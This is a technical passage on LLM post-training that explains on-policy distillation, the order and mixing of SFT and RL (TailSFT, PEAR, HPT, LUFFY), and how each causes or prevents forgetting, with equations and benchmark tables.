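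On-policy distillation is weak at teaching tokens the student almost never uses. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 while the teacher gives each 0.5. If each token has its own adjustable score, maximum-likelihood training on the teacher's text raises the rare token's score by 0.499 times the step size. Minimizing the reverse KL raises it by only 0.007 times the step size, about a seventieth as much, even when the KL is computed over the whole vocabulary. On-policy distillation therefore works best when the student can already do roughly what the teacher does, much as RL needs a policy that sometimes succeeds.

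### Merging specialists in DeepSeek-V4

With several teachers, the loss is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$th specialist. If every specialist graded every answer, the best student would give each token a probability proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities. This average favours tokens that all the specialists accept, so a single specialist could veto the others. With two equally weighted teachers, a token with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02 would end up at 0.125 if there were only one alternative, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.26. DeepSeek avoids most of this problem by matching the specialist to the task. The student learns mathematics from the mathematics specialist and programming from the coding specialist.

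This stage replaced the mixed RL stage of DeepSeek-V3.2, V4's predecessor, in which a single policy trained on several kinds of task and reward at once. DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the loss of performance common in mixed RL and in merging models by averaging their weights. A reasonable explanation for the advantage over mixed RL is that scores from a mathematics check and from a judge of writing have no natural common scale, so a developer has to decide how to weight them against each other. Distillation puts every task on the same scale, as a distance between probabilities, and each term goes to zero once the student matches that teacher. The weights $w_i$ still matter when the student is too limited to match all the teachers. DeepSeek's description of the method gives neither its values of $w_i$ nor scores for the alternatives, so its claim about performance rests on its own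 experience.

Loading more than ten teachers, which could each have over a trillion parameters, takes a lot of memory, so DeepSeek keeps their weights in shared storage and loads each one when the student's answers need grading. Saving the teachers' probabilities would also take too much space, since each position in an answer has one for every token in a vocabulary of about 128,000. DeepSeek instead saves the vector from which a teacher computes those probabilities. For a teacher the size of V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, this vector has 7,168 numbers, about an eighteenth as many. The program recomputes the probabilities from these vectors during training. It sorts the answers by teacher so that it loads each teacher's final layer only once per batch.

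R1's second SFT stage did a similar job to on-policy distillation, but with text alone. It combined one model's reasoning with another's general abilities by training the base model on answers from both. Creating the SFT data took 5,000 GPU-hours, about 3% of the project's total, and no teacher had to be in memory during training. The resulting model reasoned at least as well as the RL-trained model that had supplied the reasoning answers. The theoretical case for on-policy distillation is stronger, especially for long answers in which early mistakes compound, but it has to beat R1's high scores, which took much less engineering to achieve.

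## Demonstrations and rewards, in sequence or in one update

All the recent models in the last section except R1-Zero went through SFT before RL. The main argument for this order is that RL can reinforce only answers that the policy already produces occasionally. But SFT can also make a policy harder to improve, so some researchers have changed the SFT stage to suit the RL that follows, and others have combined demonstrations and rewards in the same update.

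### The exploration problem

If a policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, a group of $K$ samples contains at least one correct answer with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.0001$ and $K = 16$, this is 0.16%, so it takes about 625 groups, or 10,000 answers, to get one success. The other groups, in which every answer is wrong, give GRPO no learning signal. If SFT raises $p$ to 0.01, 15% of groups contain a correct answer, and 81% do at $p = 0.1$.

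Long problems easily produce such small values of $p$. If a solution takes ten steps and the policy gets each step right with probability 0.4, the whole solution is right about once in 10,000 attempts.

The average of $1-(1-p)^K$ over a set of questions is known as pass@K, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Two policies can have the same accuracy but very different pass@K. One that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@16. One that solves every question half the time also has 50% accuracy, but its pass@16 is almost 100%, so RL almost always has a correct sample to reinforce. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, therefore judge an SFT model by its pass@K, with $K$ close to the number of samples that RL will draw. They add that learning on easy questions may carry over to harder ones, so the model may still learn to solve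 a question on which it has no early successes.

### Why likelihood training followed by RL can work

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study a task on which likelihood training alone fails but RL afterwards succeeds quickly. The input is a row of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A fraction $q$ of the training examples are long and give the running product after each number. The rest are short and give only the final product.

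A network learns the long examples easily, since each step needs only one multiplication. Computing the whole product in one step is so hard to learn that the network guesses on short answers and is right half the time. The network also reproduces the proportions of its training data, so it writes a long, correct answer with probability $q$ and a short guess otherwise. Its accuracy when sampling is therefore $q + (1-q)/2$.

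With greedy decoding, where a program always takes the most probable next token, the model may never show what it has learned. A long answer begins with the first number, $x_1$, and so does half of the short guesses. Once the model has written $x_1$, it therefore continues to a long answer with probability

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)/2} = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

This exceeds one half only if $q$ is above 1/3. Below that threshold the model stops after one token, and its greedy answers are no better than chance.

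The same fraction describes the effect of RL. Suppose rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps every correct answer. Each round retains all the long answers and half of the short ones, so the share of long answers rises from $q$ to $2q/(1+q)$, which doubles their odds. A share of 5% passes the threshold of 1/3 after four rounds, and a share of one in 10,000 passes it after 13, provided each round draws enough samples to include some long answers. If the short answers were right 80% of the time instead of half, each round would multiply the odds by only 1.25.

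In experiments with 50 numbers and $q = 0.25$, a small transformer still did no better than chance under greedy decoding after 12.8 million training sequences. RL then raised its accuracy to 100% with a tiny fraction of that number. When RL began too early in training, answers grew longer but sometimes stayed wrong.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove this result for a simplified model made of linear predictors. The proof assumes that the training data contain correct long examples, that their share does not shrink exponentially as $d$ grows, and that the reward checks every step of the answer. The result depends heavily on the first assumption, because it means that the model learns the skill from likelihood training and RL only has to make the model use it.

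Results on less artificial tasks are mostly similar. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, keeping the reasoning in only 5% of the examples. Accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on full reasoning, and GRPO quickly closed the gap. The model then kept improving, with answers unlike its SFT data, which they attribute to skills from pretraining. RL failed on seven-digit multiplication when 10% of the examples showed working. The model had not learned from those examples during likelihood training in any of the three runs, so RL had no correct working to make more common.

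### Selecting and improving strategies

The product task has one good method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model two methods, each suited to a different kind of problem. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts, and replaced the numbers with scrambled symbols so that the model could not rely on arithmetic from pretraining. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result, which suits forward reasoning, where the model applies the operations in order. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits backward reasoning, where the model undoes the operations from the end.

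Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solved problems with two to five operations. One version of the data had only backward solutions, another had only forward ones, and a third mixed the two at random, regardless of problem type. They then ran GRPO, either on problems of the same length or on problems with six to nine operations. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the longer problems.

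| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.5 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| SFT, then RL on short problems | 18.4 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| SFT, then RL on long problems | 50.8 | 58.3 | 95.7 |

After about 40 RL steps, the mixed model had learned to choose the method that suits each problem, which accounts for most of its gain. RL also made the model better at carrying out a method it already had, but more slowly and only when the RL problems were longer than the SFT problems. For example, the backward-only model's accuracy on problems that ask for the starting number rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. It never learned the method needed for the other kind of problem, where its accuracy stayed at about 12%, close to the 9% expected from guessing.

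The results on combining skills were similar. Some problems chained several smaller ones together, with each answer feeding into the next. When the SFT data included chains of two, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without any chains in the SFT data, RL produced no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately. However, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which models did learn through RL to combine skills that SFT had taught one at a time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used one small model and at most 1,000 RL steps, so their results do not rule out that longer training could produce new methods.

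### When a better SFT score leads to a worse final model

These studies judge SFT by how well it prepares a model for RL. Developers often choose the SFT model with the highest accuracy, and separate teams may run the two stages. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the most accurate SFT model is a good choice for RL. They used more than a million GPU-hours to train hundreds of models of up to 12B parameters with SFT and GRPO, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

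For Llama-3-8B, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL. A high SFT score is therefore usually a good sign, but Kang and colleagues found two ways of raising it that made the final model worse. Training on the same examples eight times instead of twice improved the SFT score but lowered the score after RL. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but led to a significantly lower score after RL. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly but gains less of the reasoning that hard problems need. With Qwen3-4B, repeated SFT raised the SFT score well above the base model's but lowered the score after RL.

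In most of the experiments, two passes over half the SFT examples gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL, so the lesson is not simply to do less SFT. Kang and colleagues recommend predicting the final result from the loss on held-out solutions and from pass@K at large $K$. Using these predictors raised $R^2$, the share of variation explained, by up to 0.5.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found similar reversals when they kept the data fixed and changed the SFT loss. On logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B performed best before RL when it was trained only on tokens to which it already assigned high probability, but the model trained this way performed worst after RL. Rankings by pass@K also changed during RL, which suggests that Kang and colleagues' predictor is less reliable for comparing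 different losses.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversals to the source of the SFT data, which is often another model. Likelihood training teaches the student each step of a solution even if the student would never continue as the other model did. During RL it continues in its own way, and much of what it learned is of no use. Their remedy, PEAR, multiplies the SFT loss on token $t$ by a weight that depends on the rest of the solution:

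$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_j\mid x, y_{<j})}$$

$T$ is the length of the solution, $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the model that wrote it, and $\gamma$ is 0.999. Suppose two tokens remain. $\pi_{\text{data}}$ gave them probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The product of the ratios is $0.12/0.72$, so the current token gets about a sixth of its usual weight.

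Over thousands of tokens such products would become extreme, so Zhang and colleagues keep each ratio between about 0.92 and 1.35. A single unlikely token can therefore lower the weight by only 8%, and cutting the weight to a tenth takes about 29 such tokens. In effect, PEAR gives less weight to steps that lead into long stretches the student would not write.

For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 100,000 correct answers from Qwen3-8B, using either ordinary SFT or PEAR, and then ran the same GRPO stage on each model. The table gives percentage scores after GRPO. The averages are of accuracy across five benchmarks.

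| Starting model | AIME 2025 pass@8, SFT | AIME 2025 pass@8, PEAR | Average accuracy, SFT | Average accuracy, PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14 | 24 | 28 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 5 | 35 | 14 | 39 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21 | 35 | 39 | 43 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35 | 35 | 35 | 41 |

The abstract's 30-point gain on AIME 2025 comes from one model, and the largest model gained nothing on that measure. The distilled model's baseline is also very weak, scoring 36% on MATH-500 after ordinary SFT and GRPO, compared with 63% for the other 1.5B model. DeepSeek had already trained the distilled model to reason, so ordinary SFT on a different model's solutions probably damaged it, and much of PEAR's advantage may come from doing less damage. The other three models gained four to six points in average accuracy, which is a better guide to what PEAR adds.

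PEAR also helped when the RL problems differed from the SFT problems. After SFT on one set of logic puzzles and RL on another, Qwen3-1.7B solved 38.3% of new puzzles when the SFT stage used PEAR, compared with 13.1% when it used ordinary SFT. The 0.6B, 4B and 8B models gained 5 to 10 points from PEAR.

TailSFT, Malladi and colleagues' method, drops examples instead of reweighting tokens. It records the model's loss on every example before SFT begins. In each batch, it skips the examples whose loss has fallen most since that point and trains on the rest. It skips them because raising the probability of a solution the model can already produce doesn't improve pass@K and may lower the probability of other useful solutions.

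In a test of finding routes through a network, ordinary SFT gave the highest accuracy, but filtering out examples the model had already learned gave a much higher pass@8. On OLMo-3 7B, an open model, TailSFT changed pass@16 by between −0.2 and +3.1 points on three mathematics benchmarks and raised it by up to 16.8 points on coding. After GRPO, accuracy was up to 3.9 points higher than with ordinary SFT.

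PEAR and TailSFT seem to conflict. PEAR favours solutions to which the student already assigns a high probability, while TailSFT shifts training towards those it has learned least. They may suit different data. Giving less weight to solutions avoids wasted training when another model wrote them in a style the student can't follow, but if the student can learn the solutions, it makes more sense to focus on those it still rarely produces.

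Niu and colleagues went further in January 2026 and argued that SFT and RL cannot be decoupled. In a simple form of the argument, the first stage reaches the minimum of its own loss, so a second stage that leads to a different policy must raise that loss. Suppose SFT has exactly matched demonstrations in which answers A, B and C from the first section appear in proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The SFT loss is then at its minimum, 0.90. RL with $\beta = 1$ raises the penalised reward from 0.50 to 0.77, but it also raises the SFT loss from 0.90 to 1.17. Another round of SFT would reverse both changes.

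The reasoning is sound, but real SFT stages usually stop before reaching the minimum loss, and a higher SFT loss doesn't necessarily make a model worse. In Malladi and colleagues' network test, filtering raised the likelihood loss but still improved pass@8. The argument shows that each stage must affect the other's objective, but not that the final model must be worse.

### One formula for both gradients

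If the stages undo some of each other's work, a natural response is to use both signals at once. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, begin with a single objective:

$$J_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(y)\right] - \mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

$\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution the demonstrations come from. The forward-KL penalty amounts to a likelihood term on the demonstrations, so the loss is the same kind of hybrid as PPO-ptx, except that it uses solutions to the training problems instead of pretraining text.

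Lv and colleagues then write the gradients of many training methods as a product of four parts, which they call the unified policy gradient estimator:

$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{den}}}\;\cdot\;\hat{A}\;\cdot\;\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$$

The first part is a mask, either one or zero, that switches off updates that might be unstable. The second part divides by a probability, $\pi_{\text{den}}$. Lv and colleagues call this the "reference policy", but it is not the frozen reference model used in the KL penalty. $\hat{A}$ is the advantage, and $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ is the direction that raises the probability of the text.

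Both SFT and GRPO follow from this formula by way of the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. For SFT, the mask and the advantage are always one and the denominator is the current policy, so the product is

$$1\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_\theta}\cdot 1\cdot\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

For GRPO, the mask is PPO's clipping rule, the denominator is the policy that wrote the samples, and the advantage is the reward normalised within the group:

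$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{clip}}\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\cdot A_i\cdot\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta = \mathbb{1}_{\text{clip}}\;\rho\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

The formula is convenient for comparing methods, but it leaves out the source of the text, which Lv and colleagues treat as a separate choice. The SFT product applies to demonstrations, and the GRPO product applies to the policy's own samples.

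Lv and colleagues also conclude that SFT and RL can share a loss "without intrinsic conflict". This does not follow, because even objectives that disagree can be added together. In the example with answers A, B and C, the expected RL update raises the score of C by 0.15. If the only demonstration is B, the SFT update lowers the score of C by 0.1, although C has the highest reward. The combined change in C's score depends on $\mu$, so a developer still has to decide how much to trust the demonstrations.

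### How the combined methods choose their weights

Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), which Lv and colleagues propose, makes this decision separately for each question:

1. Sample eight answers from the current policy and check them. Let $P$ be the fraction that are correct.
2. If $P$ is at or below a threshold, train on a supplied solution by maximum likelihood and ignore the samples.
3. If $P$ is above the threshold, train on the samples with GRPO and ignore the supplied solution.

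Lv and colleagues set the threshold to zero for Qwen models, so they use SFT only when all eight answers to a question are wrong. The model would have learned nothing from those questions under GRPO, so SFT never replaces a useful RL update. If the policy has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, the question goes to SFT 92% of the time. That drops to 43% at a 10% chance and to almost zero at a 50% chance. The share of SFT therefore falls as the model improves, without a schedule. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, raising the threshold to one or two correct answers out of eight lowered the average score from 41.9% to about 39%. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is weaker at mathematics, they used a threshold of two.

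LUFFY, another method from 2025, places expert solutions in the same group as the policy's own answers and computes advantages over the whole group. If eight sampled answers are wrong and one expert solution is right, the expert solution has an advantage of 2.83 and each sampled answer has an advantage of −0.35, so the policy is still updated when all its own answers are wrong. The expert solution's advantage falls to 0.89 when half of the policy's answers are right, and to zero when all are right.

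For the expert solutions, LUFFY sets the denominator of the importance ratio to one, because the probabilities under the model that wrote them are not available. Each token's direction $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ then has weight $\hat{A}\,\pi_\theta$. A token at probability 0.01 gets a fiftieth of the weight of one at 0.5, whereas SFT would give both the same weight. This keeps the updates stable, but it gives very little weight to the tokens that the policy most needs to learn. LUFFY compensates with a shaping function, $f$, whose derivative multiplies the weight. With $f(\pi) = \pi/(\pi+0.1)$, the more likely token gets only 1.7 times the weight of the less likely one.

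SRFT combines supervised and RL losses in a single stage. According to Lv and colleagues' comparison, its RL loss treats expert solutions as LUFFY's does, with shared advantages and a denominator of one, but omits the shaping function.

CHORD, from *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025), uses separate losses for expert solutions and the policy's own answers. Jiang and colleagues describe these as a weighted SFT loss and a GRPO loss, respectively, which are added together. Lv and colleagues group CHORD with LUFFY among methods that weight tokens differently according to properties the designers consider desirable.

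Expert solutions can also help the policy find correct solutions of its own. In *UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025), the policy gets the opening steps of an expert solution and writes the rest. In the ten-step example, a policy that writes the whole solution succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, but one that starts with nine correct steps succeeds 40% of the time. RL can then teach the last step, followed by the earlier ones as the openings get shorter. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar prove that this kind of training can avoid the exponential growth in the number of samples that RL alone needs as solutions get longer. Jiang and colleagues describe another method, which applies the SFT loss to the expert's opening and the RL loss to the policy's continuation.

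### How large the gains are

Lv and colleagues compared HPT with the other approaches on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The comparison uses two averages. The first covers six mathematics benchmarks, including both AIME sets, and the second covers ARC-Challenge and GPQA Diamond, two sets of science questions outside the training domain.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mathematics average | Science average |
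|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 4.7 | 19.3 | 29.6 |
| SFT | 25.1 | 22.8 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| GRPO | 19.4 | 13.8 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 25.7 | 21.6 | 46.5 | 49.3 |
| SRFT | 18.4 | 15.5 | 44.2 | 58.7 |
| LUFFY | 26.1 | 21.8 | 49.8 | 60.1 |
| HPT | 33.0 | 21.9 | 52.7 | 62.3 |

HPT's mathematics average is 6.2 points above that of SFT followed by GRPO, and HPT also cost less to train. The gain is uneven, with HPT leading by 7.3 points on AIME 2024, or about two problems out of 30, but by only 0.3 points on AIME 2025, where SFT alone did slightly better. HPT's 13-point lead on the science questions is due more to the sequential recipe's weakness than to HPT's strength, since GRPO alone came within four points of HPT there. The separate SFT stage seems to have reduced the model's general ability, and RL did not fully restore it.

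HPT also did well on two smaller tests of exploration. On MATH-500, it solved 58 problems that GRPO did not, and missed 15 that GRPO solved. It had the highest success rate overall with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Every method that included SFT beat GRPO on that measure, as expected if expert solutions add approaches that the policy would rarely find by itself.

The comparison with the sequential recipe is limited because Lv and colleagues give benchmark scores for SFT followed by GRPO on only one model. HPT beat SFT, GRPO and LUFFY on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, with averages of 41.9% and 18.2%, but the tables for these models don't include SFT followed by GRPO. The SRFT scores come from Lv and colleagues' own implementation, because the original code was not public. These scores are close to GRPO's, about a point higher on the mathematics average and 0.1 points lower on the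 science average, and may understate the original method's performance.

HPT's lead also depends on the strength of the baseline's SFT stage. PEAR raised average accuracy after RL by four to six points on three of its four models by changing only the SFT loss. Its models and benchmarks differ from HPT's, but a gain of that size would remove most of HPT's lead in mathematics. Lv and colleagues' results therefore show that HPT beats an ordinary sequential recipe, but not that one combined stage is better than two well-designed ones. The developers of the 2026 models in the last section kept SFT and RL separate.

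Lv and colleagues trained models with at most 8B parameters, on questions whose answers a program can check. HPT also needs a complete solution to every question the policy fails, and they took these solutions from outside the model. A strong teacher can supply them for a small student, but a frontier model may have no stronger teacher, and good solutions are hardest to get for the questions it always fails.

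Preference rewards would also cause problems for HPT and LUFFY. HPT switches to SFT when no answer passes the check, but a reward model gives every answer a score, so a developer would have to choose a threshold. A policy that had learned to exploit the reward model could keep scoring above that threshold and never return to the demonstrations. LUFFY would compare the reward model's score for an expert solution with its scores for the policy's own answers in the same group. If a flawed answer scored higher than the expert solution, the update would move the policy away from the expert solution. PPO-ptx avoids both problems because its likelihood term has a fixed weight and does not depend on the reward.

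## Whether likelihood training prevents or causes forgetting

OpenAI added a likelihood term to InstructGPT's RL loss because RLHF alone had lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension and translation. But in several studies since 2025, researchers have trained copies of the same model on a new task, some by SFT and others by RL, and found that SFT damages the model's other abilities far more than RL does. SFT is pure likelihood training, so the same loss seems to prevent forgetting in one setting and cause it in the other.

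A possible resolution is that the effect depends on where the text comes from. If the texts come from a distribution $p$, the likelihood gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y \big(p(y)-\pi_\theta(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples is zero. Each text counts in proportion to the gap between its probability under the source and under the model. A pretrained model already matches its pretraining text fairly well, so a term on that text does little until RL moves the model away, and then it pulls the model back. Another model's answers differ from the start, and SFT on them pulls the model towards that other model. On unfiltered samples from the current model, the expected gradient is zero. On this account, a model forgets when training moves its distribution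 a long way, whichever loss does the moving.

### The alignment tax after InstructGPT

Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of its small models but raised those of its 13B and 52B models, even though the RL stage included no pretraining text. Model size can't be the only factor, since plain PPO lowered the SQuADv2 score of OpenAI's 175B model by a quarter.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, ran SFT on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pretraining data, and then used rejection-sampling fine-tuning to make it more helpful and harmless. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Every round drew its answers from the current model, so likelihood training on a model's own text can also cause forgetting.

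The remedies included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, penalising changes to the output probabilities, and training with LoRA. They all reduced the tax, but they reduced the reward too. Nearly always, the best trade-off came from averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

This averaging needs no further training, and a developer can try several values of $\alpha$ and keep the best. Averaging only the lowest layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues think this is because both kinds of task use the features in those layers, such as representations of words. Their final method gives each block of layers its own $\alpha$.

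Lin and colleagues also replayed pretraining text, much as PPO-ptx does. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suggest that the replayed text, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, covered too little. The ratio may also have been too low, since OpenAI had found four to one inadequate for PPO-ptx. The comparison is therefore good evidence for averaging but weaker evidence against replay.

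### SFT and RL on the same new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For SFT they used correct solutions from stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. For RL they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. A low learning rate can make any method appear to cause little forgetting, so they trained dozens of models under different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. RL raised scores on the new task while scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed. SFT reached similar new-task scores only with substantial losses on those benchmarks, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off at 3B, 7B and 14B parameters.

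Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with three other tasks: IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). Their SFT data were correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the new task and the average loss on the other tasks, which included competition mathematics and two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

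| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
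| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The losses extended to ordinary conversation. The Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO on the same task.

REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient. Apart from any KL penalty, it amounts here to likelihood training on fresh, correct answers from the policy itself. It usually learned less than SFT, which might explain why it forgot less. But on Countdown, the Qwen model gained slightly more from REINFORCE than from SFT and lost nothing, while it lost 29 points with SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion on chemistry, where the plain policy gradient behaved like GRPO. SimPO, a preference loss that uses wrong answers but trains on a fixed dataset, behaved like SFT. Neither the likelihood loss nor the lack of negative examples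 explains the forgetting, so the remaining explanation is the source of the answers.

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference to the trade-off in Chen and colleagues' experiments, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval.

### The closest correct policy

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the advantage of fresh samples with a theorem. They prove that policy gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest in KL to the starting policy, among the many that can solve the task perfectly. The proof assumes a class of policies that neural networks generally don't belong to, so the theorem is only suggestive for language models.

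They illustrate the idea with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where any digit of the same parity counts as a correct answer. Suppose the digit is a 4, and the network gives probability 0.16 to each of the five even digits and splits the remaining 0.2 among the odd ones. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling gives each even digit 0.2, which is a KL of 0.22 from the starting policy. Training on a dataset that labels every even digit 0 would also produce perfect accuracy, but with a KL of 1.83.

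In the experiment, the network first learned both digits and images of clothing, then trained on digits alone. The KL between the old and new policies, computed on the digits, predicted how much the network forgot about clothing with an $R^2$ of 0.96, for both RL and SFT. Measures of how far the weights had moved had an $R^2$ of at most 0.58. SFT on labels drawn from the closest correct distribution forgot even less than RL. This is strong evidence, at least for this network, that the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm. For the language models, the $R^2$ was lower, at 0.71. The best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, but the theorem concerns the opposite direction. The difference was small on the digits, where the opposite direction had an $R^2$ of 0.93.

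### Old samples from the same model

Chen and colleagues found that SFT can cause substantial forgetting even when a model trains on its own correct answers. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model and kept the correct ones. This method produces the correct distribution closest to the starting model, so if that closeness is what prevents forgetting, SFT on these answers should cause very little of it and RL should be unnecessary. On their two smallest models, with 1B and 1.5B parameters, forgetting averaged 17 points across the three tasks, compared with 21 for SFT on the 70B model's answers and less than 1 for GRPO. Lowering the learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more epochs.

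Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting, and the models still matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task. This is probably because a model trained on a fixed set keeps raising the probability of the answers in that set. If a prompt has two equally likely correct answers and the set contains only one, likelihood training will eventually move all the probability to that one. With fresh samples, both answers appear equally often, so the average update is zero. The measured distances fit this explanation. On MMLU, the 1B Llama model's KL from its starting point was 39.3 after SFT on its own old answers and 4.1 after GRPO.

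SFT on off-policy text can still cause little forgetting if the text is close to what the model would write after RL. Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT on answers from an RL-trained model and got the same trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting as with RL. Chen and colleagues used SFT on answers saved during a GRPO run, which caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

### Limiting each SFT update

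Another approach leaves the demonstrations alone and restricts how fast the model can move towards them. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies PPO's clipping to SFT. Every demonstrated token has an advantage of one, so the objective reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\;1+\varepsilon\right)\right]$$

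With $\varepsilon = 0.28$, a token's gradient becomes zero once its probability has risen by 28%, and stays zero until the program replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with a newer copy of the model. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 therefore needs about 16 replacements to reach 0.5.

The experiments trained two chat models on long solutions to mathematics problems. The scores are percentages. The last row for each model shows its average score on six tests of science, general knowledge and truthfulness.

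| Model | Test | Before | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | Proximal SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 38.0 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 47.0 |
| | IFEval | 73.9 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 73.0 |
| | Six other tests | 57.5 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 20.1 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| | IFEval | 78.1 | 33.5 | 34.2 | 69.8 |
| | Six other tests | 48.5 | 53.3 | 51.8 | 57.5 |

Proximal SFT lost about a point in mathematics but kept most of the ability to follow instructions. The KL penalty barely helped. It was probably computed on the mathematics data, in which case it did not directly measure how the model answered other requests. Clipping also failed after a short period of ordinary SFT, with IFEval at 55.1% for Qwen and 33.1% for Llama. Much of the damage must therefore happen early, and clipping afterwards does not repair it.

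RL did not repair the forgetting either. The researchers ran a variant of GRPO on mathematics after each kind of SFT, and IFEval scores moved by less than two points in every case. The model that began RL at 54.4% ended at 53.9%, and the one that began at 73.0% ended at 73.7%. This agrees with the finding that RL on a narrow task has little effect on other abilities, but it means that losses from SFT can persist to the end of the pipeline.

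### Memorising and generalising

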